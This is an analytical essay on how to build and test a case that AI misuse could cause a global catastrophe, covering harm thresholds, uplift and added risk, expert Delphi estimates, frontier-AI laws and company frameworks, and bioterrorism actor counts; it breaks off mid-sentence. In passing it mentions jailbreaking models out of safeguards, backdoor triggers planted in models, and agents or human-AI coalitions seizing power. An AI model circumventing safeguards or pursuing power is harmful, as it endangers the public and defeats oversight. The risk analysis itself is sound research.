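# Could AI Misuse Cause a Global Catastrophe? What a Full Case Would Have to Show

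## The argument from powerful tools and what it leaves out

AI misuse is people's deliberate use of AI systems to cause serious harm. It ranges from fraud with a cloned voice to help with a biological weapon. Writers on AI risk usually contrast misuse with misalignment, where a system does harm against its users' intentions. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) describes misuse as humans using AIs to do bad things and misalignment as AIs deciding on their own to do bad things, then suggests dropping the distinction. The distinction is still useful for a question about what people might do with AI.

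Many of these writers hold that misuse could cause a global catastrophe, but they disagree on how large an event must be to count as one. A workable definition is an event that kills at least 10 million people or does at least $10 trillion in damage, though some writers set the threshold much lower and others mean human extinction. Global catastrophic risk is then the probability of such an event over a stated period.

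### The bare argument

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives its users great power.
2. Some people want to cause mass harm.
3. Therefore AI could let those people cause a global catastrophe.

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, asks readers of its textbook to assume that advanced AI is a tool more powerful than any before it, and infers that the tool's "blast radius" could include all of humanity. Since many people would have access to the tool, one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, makes a similar but more careful argument that the fundamental danger is the raw power such systems will confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control.

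Both premises are roughly true, but "could" is ambiguous in the conclusion. If it means only that a catastrophe is possible, the conclusion is almost trivial. If it means that a catastrophe is likely enough that a government should worry, the conclusion doesn't follow, because neither premise addresses likelihood. Both premises are also true of electricity, which gives its users enormous power and which people who want to cause mass harm can buy at the same price as everyone else. To show that AI is different, the argument needs another premise.

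Several steps separate a powerful AI system from a global catastrophe. The system has to give its users the kind of power that could kill ten million people, which the ability to write excellent marketing copy does not. People who want mass harm have to get hold of it and want the harm enough to act. They have to be failing now because they lack something that AI supplies. The developer's safeguards, the police and the public health service all have to fail to stop them. Finally, the attack has to keep growing after it succeeds, because most successful attacks do their damage in one place and end there.

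AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, part of a catalogue of arguments that AI threatens human existence ("x-risk" is existential risk), fills in some of this. Its premises are that there appear to be other technologies that would endanger humanity if somebody developed them, and that AI will markedly speed up their development and widen access to them. This improves the argument by defining "power" as speed and breadth of access. A shorter list from the same group, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, raises the obvious objection that developing a catastrophic technology may not make its use highly likely. It adds that technologies destructive enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. Nuclear weapons give some support to the point about use, since no state has used one in war since 1945, but they are held by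 governments, and the premise about access concerns everybody else.

### Four terms and a burglary

A man misuses an AI system if he asks it how to open a neighbour's lock so that he can rob the house.

To succeed he must find a house that stands empty, open the lock, find something worth taking and get away. These steps are the *attack chain*: the steps from intention to harm, all of which must succeed. Give them invented chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, each assuming that the steps before it went well. The whole attempt then succeeds with probability

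$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025,$$

or one time in forty.

The burglar's 0.2 chance of opening the lock already includes whatever he can learn from free videos. If the AI system raises it to 0.4, the gain is the *uplift*, which is how much more he can do with AI than with the best tools otherwise available. Comparing him with a burglar who has never seen the internet would give a larger but useless figure. With the AI system's help, his whole attempt now succeeds one time in twenty. Even if the AI system could get him through any lock, that would rise only to one in eight, because he could still fail at the other three steps.

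*Added risk* is the risk with AI minus the risk there would be without it. It depends on how many people try as well as on how often they succeed. With $N$ attempts a year and a chance $p$ that each succeeds, the added number of burglaries is

$$N_{\text{with}}\,p_{\text{with}} - N_{\text{without}}\,p_{\text{without}}.$$

If the town sees 40 attempts a year, it suffers one burglary without AI and two with it. If the AI coaching also draws in people who would not otherwise have tried, and attempts rise to 80, the town suffers four burglaries, three more than without AI. But householders can ask the same system which lock to buy. If that brings the chance of getting past the lock back down to 0.2, the total falls to two.

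So a large uplift at one step can add little risk, and a modest uplift can add a lot if it draws in enough new people. But burglary can't cause a global catastrophe whatever these numbers are, because each burglary stops at one house. A case for global catastrophe has to describe an attack that keeps going beyond its first target.

### Who complained, and about what

Around 2018 and 2019, several researchers who favoured work on AI risk closely examined the published arguments for it and found them thin. Their criticism was mostly broader than the claim that nobody had made a detailed case for catastrophic misuse.

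In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) sorted the concrete reasons for concern into instability, lock-in of bad decisions, and accidents. He mentioned misuse by small groups in one sentence, at the end of the causes of instability, saying that some uses of AI might make it easy for terrorists to cause large-scale harm. He called many of the worries about instability plausible and clearly important, but said that most had received hardly any research attention and that "we don't really know how worried to be". These comments applied to great-power war as much as to terrorism.

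In January 2019, after a conference where he noticed how varied people's reasons for thinking AI safety important were, Richard Ngo published *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. It lists six distinct arguments, one of which is misuse. Under misuse, Ngo includes very destructive weapons invented at superhuman speed, stable totalitarianism under automated surveillance, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He also includes accidents in very large projects, so his category is wider than misuse. He asked for "more descriptions of deployment scenarios and corresponding threat models", a threat model being an account of who might do what harm by what means. He made this request about all six arguments, not misuse in particular.

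A month later Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the piece that comes closest to the complaint. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) starts from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which combined the problem of aligning an AI system with the assumption of a sudden jump in its abilities, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. Newer arguments dropped one or more of those parts, and Adamczewski observed that their proponents generally went into less detail. He discussed misuse as one of three risks unrelated to alignment and called such risks "rarely existential in scale". A reader who summarized his post in their own words in the comments was blunter, writing that the arguments "have not been sketched out in detail" and that it was not clear why misuse, totalitarianism and war should be problems for AI in particular,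 as opposed to any important technology.

Garfinkel still held this view in July 2020. In an interview featured by the Future of Humanity Institute, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he would want the arguments "much more sussed out" before urging people to leave other good work for AI. He was again referring to AI risk as a whole.

These texts support the fairly modest claim that informed sympathisers thought the arguments for AI risk, including the argument from misuse, were underdeveloped. The argument from misuse has since become better developed, most of all for biology, where the Centre for the Governance of AI has published a quantitative model of bioterrorism. The general arguments for catastrophic misuse have also improved, though unevenly.

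### The strongest general arguments

The most abstract version of this argument is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns a technology that lets small groups destroy a great deal in a world that cannot police everyone. AI Impacts gives a version for AI with three premises. Technologies may be possible that give small groups extreme destructive power without giving anyone else a defence. Some people and collectives would like to destroy humanity, or would risk doing so for other aims. Advanced AI may be such a technology, or may produce one.

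The hypothesis gives a strong reason not to rely on most people being decent. If one person in ten million would use such a device, a world of eight billion contains 800 of them, and the police would have to stop every one. But the reasoning depends on three further claims, which the hypothesis qualifies with the word "may": that the device can exist, that AI would supply it, and that no defence would appear alongside it. AI Impacts makes the same point in its list of counterarguments, saying that these considerations seem to raise the chance of the scenario, but it is not clear by how much. It is also unclear whether AI is worse in this respect than the many other technologies that speed up progress.

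Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) are far more concrete in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They wrote for a wide audience, in a style they call simplified, and say their method was to ask what could go wrong. It would be a little unfair to fault them for not calculating how likely it is. Still, their chapter on malicious use leaves readers with a strong impression that these harms are likely, and the source of that impression is worth examining.

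The chapter opens with the Tokyo subway attack of 20 March 1995, in which five members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a toxic liquid, killing thirteen people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. This establishes the premise about motive as well as any single case can, since it shows that organised people with apocalyptic aims exist and have acted on them at least once. The case also shows that wanting a catastrophe is far from causing one, since thirteen deaths are about 770,000 times fewer than ten million.

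Hendrycks and colleagues use engineered pathogens to make their case. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they note that the cost of gene synthesis has halved about every 15 months. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to create one. They reason that AI assistants could multiply that number, and therefore the risk, by orders of magnitude.

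Written out, the yearly risk is roughly

$$R = S \times a \times p,$$

where $S$ is the number of people with the skills, $a$ the share of them who try in a given year, and $p$ the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe. $R$ grows in proportion to $S$ only if $a$ and $p$ hold still while $S$ grows, and there is no particular reason why they should. Years of training may screen out people with apocalyptic aims, in which case newcomers would be more dangerous on average than today's specialists. Or newcomers may get stuck at practical steps that a trained virologist would manage, in which case $p$ falls. And a multiplier needs something to multiply. A hundredfold increase turns one chance in a million per year into one in ten thousand, and one in a thousand into one in ten. Hendrycks and colleagues give no starting value.

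Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger case about what happens after a pathogen is released. They report that omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection and sequencing, which is faster than most defences can respond. This provides a real mechanism for global reach, which the bare argument lacks. The example shows how fast a pathogen can spread, but not how many people a given pathogen would kill once governments respond. For that, they rely on the general claim that the attacker has the advantage. They also largely take uplift for granted. They note that the chatbots of 2023 could assemble expert knowledge about dangerous pathogens, but they do not compare that help with what a determined person could already find online.

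*Catastrophic AI misuse* (2025), a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, begins with scientific progress rather than terrorism. It predicts that advanced AI will compress decades of research into a few years, and quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Science has already produced chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so faster science could produce new weapons before institutions learn to control them.

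Most of the argument in the 80,000 Hours profile is about that acceleration, and its main example is AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure system. The profile gives less support for the claim that weapons would advance faster than safeguards. AI Impacts raises the natural objection that if AI supplies more thinking in general, it should also speed up whatever keeps such risks in check. The profile mentions some protective uses, such as AI that screens orders of synthetic DNA and AI that helps states avoid false alarms of a nuclear attack, but it doesn't compare how fast weapons and safeguards would advance.

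80,000 Hours acknowledges several other weak points. It thinks cyberattacks alone would not come near an extinction-level event, though they might open the way to other weapons. It also thinks rogue states and terrorists are less likely than large companies and leading governments to control AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction. They might still get it by tricking a model out of its safeguards, stealing one, or using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The profile gives no probability for any of these routes. It does give two estimates for related risks. It puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at 1 in 3, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 from all unforeseen human-made risks together. The risk of AI misuse cannot be calculated from either figure.

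A less famous argument in the AI Impacts catalogue does more than any of these to explain why AI in particular might matter. Until now, large projects have needed the labour of many people. This has held back projects that most people would refuse to join, and especially those that others would work to stop, such as killing everyone. According to this argument, AI will let large projects go ahead with very few people, which will help these projects most. Electricity did not favour them in this way. The argument also bears on Aum Shinrikyo, which had to find and keep recruits. AI Impacts lists one objection, that the argument "poses an effect, but says nothing about its strength", and the same objection could be made to nearly everything in this literature.

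In an overview of misuse through transformative AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk rates each scenario's likelihood, given a baseline picture of the future, and separately its severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe. Each scenario comes with an example story, which the Center calls speculative. These ratings are more definite than saying misuse "could" cause a catastrophe, but the likelihoods still depend on a whole assumed future.

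### What 272 experts believe

Another way to get numbers is to ask experts. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions over several anonymous rounds, and members can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts who reported relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of loss. That is a tenth of the deaths and a hundredth of the loss in the yardstick given earlier.

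The category nearest to catastrophic misuse is weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the panel gave a 21% chance that harm in this category would reach the catastrophic level if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and a 12% chance if they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included this one, more than chose any other.

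Those numbers are alarming and carry some weight as evidence, but they are not a step-by-step argument that a catastrophe could happen. Saeri and colleagues say the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and their account of the method shows why the figures can't replace such an argument. The category runs from national programmes for autonomous weapons to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools. Experts may also have pictured different causal pathways to the same threshold. One may have imagined a very expensive year of ransomware and another an engineered epidemic, and the average of their answers describes neither. Because the figures come without a chain of reasoning, a reader who finds 21% too high has no specific step to dispute.

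The drop from 21% to 12% is hard to use for a similar reason. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies, so the nine-point drop cannot be attributed to any particular safeguard. The panel also did not estimate how likely the same harms would be without AI, so the 21% does not measure how much risk AI adds.

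The panel's estimates may also be poorly calibrated. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and they rated risks in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues point to research in which such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Even with mitigations in place, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These figures may be partly inflated because panellists divided 100 points among five boxes and may have been reluctant to leave any box empty. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used thresholds such as 800 million deaths, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects disagreement rather than different definitions of catastrophe.

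Surveys of concern are even vaguer. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, Grace and colleagues found that 73% of the AI researchers surveyed felt "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether respondents thought this was likely, or unlikely but terrible.

### What a full case must show

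A case that a sceptic could check, and dispute at a particular step, would have to establish five things:

1. a stated threshold of harm, with the actors and the point of comparison named;
2. people who would try, and roughly how often;
3. help from AI that those people now lack;
4. safeguards and defences that fail to stop them;
5. a mechanism that carries one attack to global scale.

The risk could be large even though nobody has shown all five in a general argument, because an incomplete argument can still have a true conclusion. Ngo gives an example from nuclear history. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a worried person might have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction much larger than expected, or political upheaval. Those reasons would have looked scattered and sketchy, but the concern was valid. Somebody in 1935 could hardly have filled in the five lines above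 for the atomic bomb.

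## Stating the claim: how much harm, by whom, compared with what

"AI misuse could cause a global catastrophe" is hard to test, because almost no evidence could count against it. A century without a catastrophe would fit the word "could" as well as a catastrophe next spring would. A claim that evidence could refute has to be more specific, for example:

> Between 2027 and 2036, access to AI will raise the probability that a lone actor causes an epidemic killing at least 10 million people by at least one percentage point, compared with a world in which the same people have search engines and textbooks but no AI models.

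A lone actor here means one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from any state or organisation. The claim is invented and may well be false, but it specifies the size of the harm, the period, the actors, the comparison and the probability that counts as serious. Changing any one of these can change the answer. For instance, a yearly risk of one in a thousand is about 1% over a decade and almost 10% over a century, so two people who agree about the yearly risk can quote figures that differ roughly tenfold.

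Even so, ten years without a catastrophe would barely test the claim. Someone who thinks the risk over a decade is 1% gives that outcome a 99% probability, and someone who thinks the risk is zero is certain of it, so neither would learn much if it happened. The useful evidence is about how many people attempt an attack, how much AI helps them, and how often somebody stops them. Nobody can gather that evidence until the claim specifies the people and the kind of attack.

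### How large a catastrophe

The threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion comes from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They meant it as a clear case of a global catastrophe, considered ten thousand deaths too few, and left the range in between vague. Testing a claim requires a more exact threshold, and ten million deaths is the natural choice.

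Other scholars set the minimum harm as a share of the world's population. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) put it at a tenth, and Atkinson (1999) at a quarter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a threshold closer to Bostrom and Ćirković's, either several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

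Extinction is the most demanding standard, and RAND researchers have studied scenarios for it separately. It is narrower than existential risk, which Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines to include any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, even if billions of people survive.

Lawmakers chose far smaller numbers. California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Under the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act, which has the same figures, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according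 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. An earlier California State Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of 100 people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives 100 deaths as New York's first figure.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets its threshold for harm between those of the lawmakers and the scholars. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, uses "severe harm" for an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

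Three hypothetical events show how much the choice matters. An attack on hospital computers kills 200 patients and costs $2 billion. One engineered epidemic kills 150,000 people, and another kills 12 million. The table classifies the epidemics by deaths alone and is based on the assumption that a frontier model contributed to all three events in a way that the state laws cover.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | 200 deaths, $2 billion | 150,000 deaths | 12 million deaths |
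|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | more than 50, including serious injuries | more than $1 billion | yes | yes | yes |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | more than 50, including serious injuries | more than $1 billion | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | thousands, including grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | no | yes | yes |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | no | left vague | yes |
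| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 10% of humanity, about 800 million | none | no | no | no |
| Atkinson | 25% of humanity, about 2 billion | none | no | no | no |
| Extinction | everyone, about 8 billion | none | no | no | no |

The hospital attack counts as "catastrophic" under California law, but its death toll is 50,000 times smaller than the ten million needed for a global catastrophe. The legal threshold of 50 people is 200,000 times lower than ten million, and OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" is three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower. The epidemic that kills 12 million people passes the ten-million threshold, but it kills about 0.15% of humanity, less than a sixtieth of what the 10% definition requires.

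A state that wants developers to plan for disasters has good reason to start at 50 deaths. But it is a mistake to take the word "catastrophic" from a statute and use it in an argument about ten million deaths. OpenAI works with two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion and notes that OpenAI's other framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

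OpenAI has also changed its terms. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used "catastrophic risk" for death or severe harm to "many individuals". The 2025 version replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm" and "many individuals" with "thousands". The terms may change again, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

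### Total risk and added risk

Suppose two kinds of attack would each kill ten million people. Without AI, one is very rare and the other much more common. AI makes the rare attack 50 times as likely and the common attack only 10% more likely.

| | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Multiple | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare attack | 1 in a million | 50 in a million | 50 | 49 in a million |
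| Common attack | 10,000 in a million | 11,000 in a million | 1.1 | 1,000 in a million |

AI adds about twenty times as much risk through the common attack, even though it makes the rarer one fifty times as likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason. Its example is that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

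The total risk can also mislead. The common attack has a 1.1% chance of happening each year, but ten elevenths of that risk would exist without AI. A small added risk can still matter. For the rare attack, an added yearly chance of 49 in a million of ten million deaths works out to an average of 490 deaths a year, which most governments would pay something to prevent.

Added risk also depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that this could be a world without current AI systems, a world with all of them, or a world with only the competitors' systems. OpenAI sets its baseline by date. It tracks a risk closely only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that the attacker could not achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021.

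Comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date shows how small increases in risk add up. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely than the one before, every developer can honestly report a small increase, yet by the tenth model the attack is 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start. A moving baseline can also give companies an excuse for recklessness, and Koessler and colleagues worry that each developer might behave that way partly because it expects its competitors to.

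OpenAI has a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. These conditions help, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A government asking whether AI as a whole endangers the world should compare it with a world without AI. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know what attackers can already get elsewhere. California's SB 53 also includes a comparison. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm the model did not materially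 contribute to.

### What probability counts as serious

A *risk threshold* is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as the probability of a given level of harm. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

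Regulators set these limits in three main ways: they look at the risks people already accept, such as driving, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to copy, so many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

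Limits copied from existing rules give very different answers for a global catastrophe. Under the individual limit of one in a million per year, an event that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, or one person in 800, could have a yearly probability of 1 in 1,250 without exceeding the limit on average. The most lenient limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people is also one in a million per year. Scaling that limit to 10 million deaths, while keeping the expected number of deaths the same, gives one in ten billion per year. The first answer is eight million times the second. Neither rule was designed for a harm that could reach the whole world, so anyone who calls the risk from AI "serious" has to choose a number and defend it.

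The threshold also depends on how much the claim covers. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Similarly, the threshold for one kind of AI attack should be lower than the threshold for all misuse combined. The period also needs to be chosen carefully, since Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would suit a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

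Koessler and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, because there is little data from past incidents and the rarest events are the hardest to estimate. So they recommend that a company set a risk threshold, work out which abilities of a model would push the risk above it, and then mostly test for those abilities rather than estimate the risk directly. A *capability threshold* is the test result at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues observed that in 2024 companies seemed to set these thresholds mostly by asking whether an ability might lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was.

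OpenAI's later documents only partly address this complaint. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 did. The framework associates this level with more frequent terrorism using known agents. It mentions "millions of deaths" only at the next level, "Critical", where a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent or could complete the whole process without human intervention. A model that reaches "High" may therefore be far from causing a global catastrophe.

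OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company estimates the probability of harm for several kinds of risk, but the framework's tiers describe abilities and don't set an acceptable probability. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state laws require developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. But the laws' definition doesn't put a number on a "foreseeable and material" risk. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it was reporting an ability and left open the probability of a catastrophe.

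### Where misuse begins and ends

Misuse has to be deliberate. If a company skips its safety tests and its model then shuts down a power grid, the company has not misused the model, though it may deserve much of the blame.

*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post from early 2023, argues that dividing risks into accidents and misuse does damage. It compares most existential risk from AI to climate change, because developers knowingly accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. In its view, calling the result an accident lets them off too lightly, and calling it misuse suggests a supervillain. Several commenters replied that the distinction concerns what the operators wanted, and that blame is a separate matter. One pointed out that the presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty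 of blame.

The commenters' reading works better for estimating risk. If terrorists use a carelessly released model, the terrorists are misusing it, and the developer's carelessness helps explain why the safeguards failed. The estimate can then include both the misuse and the carelessness without implying that the developer intended mass murder.

People can also cause more harm than they intend. A criminal might write self-spreading ransomware to extort a few companies and end up closing hospitals on four continents. This is misuse because he meant to do serious harm, even though he did not intend a catastrophe. A claim limited to people who want mass death would exclude this case.

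Anyone making a claim about AI misuse should state whether it covers terrorists, states or both. California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of "catastrophic risk", so a disaster caused by that activity could be a global catastrophe and still fall outside the definition. Ngo argues that military programmes are probably behind most of the worst biological weapons, and that including them can reverse the policy advice. Someone who fears terrorists may want fewer open-weight models, while someone who fears states may want more, because hostile states will have AI anyway and open models help defenders.

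The hardest cases involve AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Suppose someone tells an agent to ruin a rival company, then leaves it unsupervised to choose the targets and methods. Ngo starts his case for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment with cases like this. He argues that, apart from the initial instruction, the agent's behaviour would look much the same if it had formed the plan by itself.

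Ngo finds the same overlap in technical work. Developers need to monitor both users and models, and can use many of the same tools for both. Searching a model for a hidden trigger planted by an attacker is much like checking whether it will one day abandon its apparent goals. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" instead, meaning a group of humans and AIs trying to take power illegitimately, and thinks that most safety work can proceed without knowing whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

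Chin keeps the two questions apart by treating intention and autonomy as separate dimensions. If an agent acts on a person's harmful instruction, that is misuse, even if it acts with great autonomy. If its owner had only asked it to raise profits and it decided to ruin a rival, that would be misalignment. SB 53 puts more weight on autonomy. By Goodwin's account, its definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without "meaningful human oversight". That would include attacks by either agent, but perhaps not those by a hacker who directs a model's every step.

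OpenAI has a practical reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment, since it plans separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models. Customer checks can keep a terrorist away from a dangerous model, but they don't stop a model from causing harm unprompted. Training a model to reliably follow instructions helps against misalignment, but it also makes the model more useful to a terrorist who gets past the other safeguards.

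Ngo is persuasive about monitoring agents, where the same tools catch both problems. His replacement is less useful for estimating risk. A group that wants to seize power fits his definition well, but a cult that wants everyone dead may have no interest in power. Estimating misuse also requires counting the people who would try, and misalignment has no equivalent number. Some cases will still be mixed. One commenter on the forum post imagined a would-be dictator who loses control of his AI, and classed the result as an accident because the dictator's wishes no longer affect it. An estimator could reasonably class it as misuse, as long as they don't count the same disaster in both totals.

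### Who has to prove what

When evidence is thin, the conclusion depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. One view is that developers should bear it, because they create the risk, profit from it and know the most about their models. The opposite view is that those who warn of a catastrophe should bear it, because no developer can prove that nobody will ever misuse a model, and critics can always describe another possible disaster.

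High stakes give a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but they don't make small probabilities easier to estimate. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that ten million people die amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. A yearly risk of one in a million that a billion people die amounts to the same number, but there may be no evidence to tell one in a million from one in a billion.

Koessler and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between two errors. A false alarm can deprive society of a useful model's benefits, and a missed danger can lead to deaths. Neither companies nor governments can settle the matter alone, because companies know what their models can do and governments hold the intelligence about who might attack. Companies also have an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate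 different steps of an attack, which makes the total harder to manipulate.

OpenAI's rules shift the burden of proof from one stage to the next. Before the company tracks a risk closely, those worried about it must identify a causal pathway from AI to severe harm. Once a threshold exists, the burden moves to those who want to release the model. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, though this evidence concerns what the model does unprompted and reveals little about what customers might do.

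The amount of proof required should also depend on the policy it is meant to justify. Checking the identity of customers who want the most capable biology models is fairly cheap, and a company can drop the checks if they prove useless, so a plausible pathway to mass harm may be enough to justify them. A permanent ban on open-weight models would burden researchers and small companies far more. Its supporters should have to estimate how much risk those models add and state what they are comparing them with.

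## Estimating who would try, and how often

A rough estimate of how many people will attempt an attack in a given year is the number of people able to carry it out times the *attempt rate*, which is how many per million of them would try in a year. If 50,000 people could carry out an attack and 0.2 per million of them try each year, the estimate is one attempt by a capable person per century.

An estimator has to estimate the number of attempts separately for lone actors, organised groups and states, then add the results. Potential lone actors number in the millions, and almost none of them will try. Organised groups with money and apocalyptic aims are so few that an estimator can list them by name. There are only about 200 states, and each one's choice depends on its government and its enemies, so a rate per million is no use for them. States also have a worse record than terrorists. *Existential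 Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that Japan caused an epidemic in China during the Second World War.

Many of the available numbers concern lone actors who might start an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates how often they would start one with and without AI. It counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people, a thousandth of the ten million deaths in a global catastrophe.

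### How many people could do it

Righetti starts with the number of degrees American universities award each year, multiplies by the number of graduating classes still of working age, removes people who could not afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. This gives about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others.

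Most of them could not make a virus. After allowing for the laboratory work and everything else that can go wrong, Righetti is left with about 22,000 of the biologists, 100,000 of the graduates and 49,000 of the others. These figures are much less certain than the degree counts, because the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly about how hard the laboratory work is. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats it as a myth that the growth of amateur biology gives terrorists the knowledge and tools they need. If that is right, the 49,000 in particular may be far too high.

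Whether the few experts matter more than the many novices depends on how many steps an attack has. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a risk chain model, in which an actor must complete a series of steps to get from intention to event. Stronger actors are more likely to succeed at each step.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are a million weak actors, each with a 0.3 chance of passing each step, and a thousand strong actors, each with a 0.9 chance. If everyone tried, the expected number of successes in a group of $n$ actors facing $N$ steps would be $n \times p^N$, where $p$ is each member's chance of passing one step.

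| Steps | Successes among 1,000,000 weak actors | Successes among 1,000 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90,000 | 810 |
| 6 | 729 | 531 |
| 8 | 66 | 430 |
| 10 | 6 | 349 |

The weak actors outnumber the strong by a thousand to one, but each extra step cuts their relative advantage to a third. The two groups are equally dangerous when the number of steps is

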